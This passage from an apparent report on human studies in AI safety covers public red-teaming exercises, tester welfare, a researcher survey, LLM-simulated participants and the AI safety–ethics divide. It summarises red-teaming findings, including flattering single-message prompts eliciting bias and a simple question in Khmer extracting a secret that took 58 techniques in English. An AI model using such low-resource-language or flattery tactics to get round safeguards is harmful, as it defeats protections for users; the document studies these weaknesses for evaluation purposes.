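GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that ARIA should inform future standards and is not a certification programme. As a result of the pilot, NIST wants to add margins of error, and possibly weights, to its own scoring. NIST has not reported that any of the five organisations changed an application or a risk estimate.

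### Nine countries and their languages

Most red teaming is done in English and focuses on Western biases. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence brought together 54 specialists in subjects such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries to test four models for cultural bias. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how the specialists first decided which biases matter most in their own countries. The Indian group added caste to the exercise's standard categories, and the South Korean group added physical appearance.

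The specialists wrote as ordinary users would. They submitted 2,209 answers as biased, and annotators accepted 1,335 of them. Of the accepted answers, 86% took only one message to elicit. Flattering questions worked well, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people.

Regional languages accounted for 69% of the accepted cases and English for 31%. This suggests weaker safeguards outside English, but the shares don't account for how many messages participants sent in each language. If they sent 2.3 times as many in regional languages as in English, the models failed equally often in both. IMDA acknowledges that the participants' language skills influenced the result.

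A second round in 2026, with over 80 participants from 14 countries, tested whether applications leak confidential data. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a participant who needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to extract a secret in English, while a single simple question in Khmer was enough. This example comes from one person and one application, so it can't be used to estimate the difference between the languages.

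IMDA planned to build benchmarks from the first round's data, which would change what developers can test for. Neither of its reports names a developer that altered a model or a risk assessment.

### Who counts as the public?

Hacker convention attendees and linguistics professors are not typical chatbot users, but that matters little when the aim is to discover unknown failures, because one person who finds a dangerous answer is enough. Variety among testers is more useful than a representative sample. Weidinger and colleagues note that most testers in earlier red-teaming projects were white, heterosexual and not disabled, so some failures may have gone unnoticed because nobody thought to look for them.

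To estimate how common a problem is, researchers need testers who resemble the users, and enough of them. Suppose that a fault affects 5% of users. The chance that none of 19 field testers encounters it is

0.95¹⁹ = 38%

Field testing on the scale of the NIST pilot would therefore often miss such a fault completely.

Public participation can also mean giving people a say in what counts as harm. Data & Society's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) lists community concerns among the reasons to organise public exercises. The workshops before the Singapore exercise came closest to this, although the participants were specialists speaking about their countries. Ordinary residents might have chosen different biases to test for.

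### The strain on testers

People who test an AI for hate speech have to provoke it and read it. STAR's testers held an average of 37 hostile conversations each, typically about 16 turns long. Matching testers to the targeted groups adds to the burden, because the people best placed to recognise abuse of a group are the people it insults. Members of the targeted groups judged most of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes and carried out half of the attacks.

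Weidinger and colleagues built breaks and chances to opt out into the work. They paid testers by the hour at local living-wage rates, so testers had no reason to rush. The results cover the model and the ratings but not how testers felt afterwards, so they don't show whether these sensible precautions were enough. A short questionnaire some weeks later would have provided some evidence.

Weidinger and colleagues suggest that in future, developers could reduce exposure by having software try the routine attacks and leaving only difficult cases to people, but those cases may well be the most upsetting. NIST's stand-ins avoided the problem because reading a spoiler does little harm, but they also made the results less relevant to hate speech.

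### Publicity or evidence

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues subtitled their 2024 paper *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" The suspicion of theater is understandable, because a contest with thousands of participants and White House support makes companies appear to be submitting to scrutiny, even if they never have to say what they did with the results. At DEF CON, the missing company labels also protected each developer from unfavourable comparison.

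The organisers found evidence that simple conversational tricks worked across a range of models. They also had goals besides measurement. Data & Society's research with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance found that such exercises can teach people about the limits of AI, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Red-Teaming for Public Interest AI*. But a risk assessor may learn very little from an event that succeeds as education.

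The follow-up at DEF CON in 2024 was better designed to produce evidence. Participants tested a single named model, OLMo, against written claims about what it should do, and reported behaviour that contradicted them. *To Err is AI* (2024) counts 495 participants, 200 reports and $7,400 in rewards. A developer can learn from such a report which claim the model failed to meet. The number of reports reveals little about how safe OLMo was, because the organisers had deliberately made the claims impossible to meet.

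The timing of these events limits what they can change. Data & Society and its partner found that red teaming can be more effective while a system is still in development. According to CyberScoop, the 2023 contest exposed wide gaps in the safety systems of models that were already on the market. Companies could still repair those models, but the findings came too late to affect the decision to release them.

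## Why studies of people remain uncommon in AI safety

Trials and public tests have made research on people more visible, but it remains a small part of AI safety research. To find out why, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, a team mostly at the University of Toronto, surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or AI ethics and interviewed 17 of them for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026).

### What 93 researchers said

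Most of the participants came from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which attracts technical safety researchers as well as ethicists and policy specialists. Bo and colleagues wrote to attendees who had a senior position or at least one published paper. They also advertised on social media and approached people who had written influential papers. Nobody was paid. The sample had 32 technical researchers, who train, test or analyse models, and 26 sociotechnical researchers, from fields such as psychology and human-computer interaction. Another 25 participants worked on governance and 10 on ethics and philosophy, and this last group was too small for most of the statistical tests.

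Participants rated how often they use various kinds of human study and how much they would like to use them. In every group, interest in each kind of study was rated higher than current use. Sociotechnical researchers gave the highest ratings for both. But stating interest requires no commitment, and the question was about how useful a method would be "if incorporated", so the answers don't show what participants would give up to use it.

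The survey also described four risks and asked how useful certain methods would be against each. Some methods involved people, such as testing a safeguard with users, and others did not, such as building an automated benchmark. In simplified form, the result was

preference for human methods = 0.74 − 0.38 (if the risk is low) − 0.33 (if it lies in the future) − 0.32 (if the researcher is technical)

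on a five-point scale. For biased decisions in courts and hospitals, a serious present risk, sociotechnical researchers therefore preferred human methods by 0.74 points and technical researchers by 0.42. For human extinction, a serious future risk, the figures are 0.41 and 0.09. Technical researchers thus still favoured studying people for present harms, but were almost indifferent for the danger that first motivated much of AI safety. The comparison depends on a handful of examples, however. The human methods on offer for extinction were working with expert red teamers and interviewing teams that had deployed powerful systems, and someone who thought little of those two might like others.

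Technical researchers also collaborated less with other disciplines than the sociotechnical and governance groups did.

The survey probably overstates enthusiasm for human studies across the field. Only seven of the 93 respondents worked in industry and two in government, and 91% were in North America or Europe. At least ten of the 17 interviewees had some experience of research with people. Bo and colleagues, who all do such research, argue plausibly that the sceptics who did not take part would have widened the gap between disciplines.

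### Time, money and participants

The researchers rated how badly various obstacles had affected their ability to study people, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact).

| Obstacle | All groups | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Not knowing how to run such a study | 1.6 | 1.9 |
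| Doubts about usefulness or robustness | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Ethics rules and other compliance | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Effect on career | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Technical and sociotechnical researchers gave the same rating, 1.1, to doubts about whether human studies are useful. Technical researchers gave a higher rating to not knowing how to run one (1.9, against 0.9 for sociotechnical researchers). This suggests that technical researchers avoid these studies more because they don't know how to run them than because they doubt their usefulness. But the question was for people to whom it applied, so anyone who had never wanted to study people could have skipped it.

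One technical researcher had fully planned a neuroscience-based study of people using AI, at an estimated cost of $300,000, but could not run it after losing a major grant. Another interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. The planned study was an expensive type, and costs vary widely among studies of people. The month-long ChatGPT trial paid its participants about $98,000 in total, before other expenses, while Heiding's 2024 phishing trial needed only about $500 in rewards.

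Time is harder to save. One interviewee had to recruit repeatedly because scammers posed as qualified participants, and others struggled to reach doctors and patients. Fieldwork also depends on building trust with partner organisations, and a governance researcher said this can take ten times as long for a smaller study. An interviewee's colleague who ran large human studies wanted to go back to benchmarks, where a few months' work produces a finished result.

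Career worries scored low on average but were serious for some junior researchers. One doctoral student described slipping social questions into work that still looked like ordinary AI research, because the student's adviser cared only about benchmarks. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she feared that colleagues would see them as "'woman' research" and doubt that she belonged.

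Bo and colleagues point out that grant programmes such as OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and AISI's Alignment Project have mainly targeted technical work, and they want funders to allow for the higher cost of human studies. They also recommend joint supervision for students whose main adviser can't teach these methods. Many companies and non-profits have no board to review the ethics of such studies. A manager at one non-profit gets around this by funding students at universities.

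### Poor controls, vague measures and outdated models

Some researchers have better reasons than cost for preferring other methods. A governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that existing randomised trials of people working with AI are "really methodologically poorly designed and not controlled". An ethicist objected to the way researchers define and measure trust in AI. A technical researcher in industry said developers update some models too often to test each version on people. Online workers and undergraduates are easy to recruit but may have little in common with the people at risk.

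Some of the largest trials have these faults. The month-long ChatGPT trial had no group without a chatbot, and the models in the biology laboratory trial were out of date by the time its results appeared.

Vague measures are as much of a problem in tests without people. The same industry researcher complained that colleagues invent an arbitrary scale from 0 to 100 and treat it as the measure of goodness. Poor controls are a reason to design trials better. Specialists in human-computer interaction have already worked on some of the difficulties, such as making tasks realistic, but Bo and colleagues note that the people who run uplift trials rarely draw on that work.

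The objection that models keep changing is the hardest to answer. An estimate of how many people one chatbot can persuade goes out of date when the chatbot does, but an explanation of why people make a mistake can last much longer, as Adams and Sasse's account of password habits did.

Avoiding human studies can also mislead a whole field. Researchers in explainable AI developed many ways to show users how a model reached its answer, assuming this would help users make better decisions. When others tested the explanations on people, they found that explanations could increase overreliance and make decisions worse.

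There is a good case for small qualitative studies too. One sociotechnical researcher said that "you can still learn a lot from 10 people" with careful work and the right questions. If 30% of users have a certain problem, the chance that at least one of ten randomly chosen interviewees has it is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%

Ten interviews can show how a problem arises and help researchers decide what to ask in a larger survey, but they can't show whether it affects 30% or 50% of a group. A technical interviewee suspected that qualitative evidence is easier to manipulate than numbers. That is a fair worry when one person chooses which quotations to report. Researchers can reduce the risk by having several people independently sort the interviews into themes, as Bo and colleagues did.

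### Can a language model stand in for people?

A cheaper option is to simulate the participants with a language model. The researcher describes a person to the model, such as a 45-year-old nurse who votes Republican, asks how that person would answer, and repeats this for thousands of invented people.

The strongest evidence in favour comes from *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, a paper in *Nature* led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar. Her team collected 70 survey experiments, with 119,330 American participants and 469 measured effects, and had GPT-4 simulate the answers. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues with slightly different data, reported a correlation of 0.85 between simulated and real effects, at least as good as human forecasters achieved.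 The model had not simply memorised the answers, since many of the experiments came out after its training data ended.

A high correlation shows that the model ranks effects well, but not that the predicted sizes are right. If three real effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and the simulated ones are 5, 10 and 15, the correlation is perfect although every prediction is five times too large. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) used language models to repeat a survey experiment on how accurate people think a claim is. The models reproduced the direction of several effects but not consistently their size.

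One cause is that simulated people resemble each other too closely. Psychologists often measure an effect as

d = difference between the group averages / standard deviation

A difference of 5 points among real people with a standard deviation of 20 gives an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.25. If simulated people show the same difference but a standard deviation of 4, d becomes 1.25. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, found that leading general-purpose models misjudged d by 1.25 to 3.90 on average. They trained a model called Chiron on human data to correct this. On experiments it had not seen, Chiron predicted the direction of the effect correctly 90.5% of the time and misjudged d by 0.22.

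That is a large improvement, but many effects in AI safety are smaller than the remaining error. In the month-long ChatGPT trial, the largest difference between randomly assigned conditions was about 0.15 standard deviations. A simulation with an average error of 0.22 could easily miss an effect of that size or show one that doesn't exist.

Models do much worse at predicting individuals. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built simulated copies of real people from their answers to more than 500 questions. They then compared the copies' answers with the people's own in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answers and their copy's was 0.20. The copies were no more accurate than simulations that used only 14 facts such as age, income and party, although their answers correlated somewhat better with the real ones.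 In estimating the group's average opinion, the simulation was only about as accurate as asking ten real people.

Simulated surveys can also mislead an assessor about which groups are at risk. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares four models' answers with real people's answers to two large social surveys. No model predicted individuals' answers better than the best simple statistical method fitted to human data, and the models' answers differed between groups in ways that real people's answers did not.

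### Simulated reliance, persuasion and complaints

AI safety researchers need to know how people respond to AI, and LLM-simulated users can be poor substitutes for people. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, revisited an experiment in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. People relied on 90.1% of confidently worded answers about college mathematics and 14.6% of hesitant ones. One simulated user relied on 5.2% of the confident answers, another relied on 83.3% of the hesitant ones, and a third never relied on the AI.

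The best model in a separate test still missed the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. It misjudged differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, by 8.3 points, while assuming no differences would have produced an error of 4.6 points. Wang and Hu tested only older open models, so newer ones may do better.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), however, found in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* that more capable models were not reliably better at imitating human users. In the study, 451 people asked an AI customer service agent to change flights or return goods, and 31 simulated users attempted the same 165 tasks. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to human users, the best simulation scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulated users were too cooperative, supplied all their details at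 once and rarely protested at mistakes. The agent therefore succeeded more often with them than with people, which would make it look more dependable than it is.

The size of the error also depends on whom the model imitates. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for similar tasks and found that simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

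In persuasion research, simulation tends to exaggerate the danger. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025) reports that simulated participants increased their intention to protect the environment more than real ones did. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that the ranking of AI persuaders can also change with the choice of simulated listener. An assessor could therefore judge the wrong model to be the most persuasive, and correcting for exaggeration would not fix that error.

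Simulation is safer as an addition to human data. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, examine ways of combining the two. In its simplest form, the idea is

corrected average = average simulated answer + average of (real answer − simulated answer)

Suppose a model simulates 10,000 people, who give a chatbot an average trust rating of 60. Researchers also question 200 real people, whose average rating is 52. The model predicted an average of 58 for those same 200 people, which is 6 points too high, so the corrected average is 54. The real answers remove the model's bias, and the simulated ones can make the estimate more precise.

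The saving depends on how well the model predicts individuals. At best, the number of real people needed falls by r², where r is the correlation between real and simulated answers. With the 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found, r² is 0.04, a saving of 4%. (The correlation of 0.85 compares whole experiments, not people, so it doesn't belong in this formula.)

Researchers can also use simulated participants to test a questionnaire. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes reading a model's reasoning to see whether people from different backgrounds might understand a question differently. Errors in the simulation matter less here because real people answer the final version.

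### The division between AI safety and AI ethics

Many researchers who study people affected by AI belong to a separate community, AI ethics. They investigate discrimination, working conditions and other harms of existing systems, often by interviewing people or involving those affected in the research. AI safety grew out of the fear that future systems might escape human control, and its researchers mostly test and modify models. Some ethicists argue that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI already harms. Some engineers reply that demands for justice and inclusion are too vague to build into a model.

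In 2023 the British government put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI, the forerunner of AISI. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, objected that large AI companies were investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems. They considered the technical agenda inadequate and wanted researchers to study AI together with the society around it. That November, Lazar helped organise a meeting between people working on AI safety and people working on current harms, described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024).

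Publication records show that AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. They describe the links between the fields as fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths from one field to the other. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration would appear in any network of the same shape. Their classification also suggests a less complete split, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had work matching keywords from both fields.

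Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers on how far each one engages with the other field and combines ideas from both. They classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengaged". Of the other 163, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 connected them, and 32 attacked the other field.

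The 95.4% figure overstates the hostility, because an engineer writing about a narrow fault in image recognition may have no reason to discuss AI ethics. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

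When they compared methods, they found that the safety papers used almost no participatory research, in which affected people help shape the work. However, they deliberately excluded self-described sociotechnical AI safety work, where such methods would be most likely to appear.

Researchers in all groups complained about time and money, so the division between them can't be the main reason human studies are uncommon. It probably helps explain why technical researchers know less about how to run such studies. An ethicist told Bo and colleagues that it was hard to connect people who want to study users with people who know how. Joint conferences may help, but interviewees found the exchanges at the 2026 meeting superficial, and one said that "the safety groups have money and presence".

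### Human-washing

Funders or conferences could respond to the shortage by requiring researchers to include human participants. Bo and colleagues warn that this could lead to "human-washing", their term for superficially including human subjects to make research appear valid. Some interviewees complained of human studies that could not answer their own research questions, but Bo and colleagues don't identify any particular study as human-washing.

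A company could, for example, give 50 people its chatbot and 50 others a search engine, find no significant difference in how many complete a dangerous task, and announce that research with real people has shown the chatbot to be safe. Like the early biology trials, a comparison this small could easily miss a doubling of the success rate. The company would have learned very little, but its report would look more convincing than one based on a benchmark.

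Published standards for trials include reporting how uncertain a result is, which makes a bad study harder to hide. A reader can also ask what result would have led the company to delay the release or add a safeguard. If the company can't name one, the participants had no influence on its decision. Bo and colleagues want AI safety researchers to understand the methods of neighbouring fields, even if not all of them run human studies. That understanding would also make a bad study easier to recognise.
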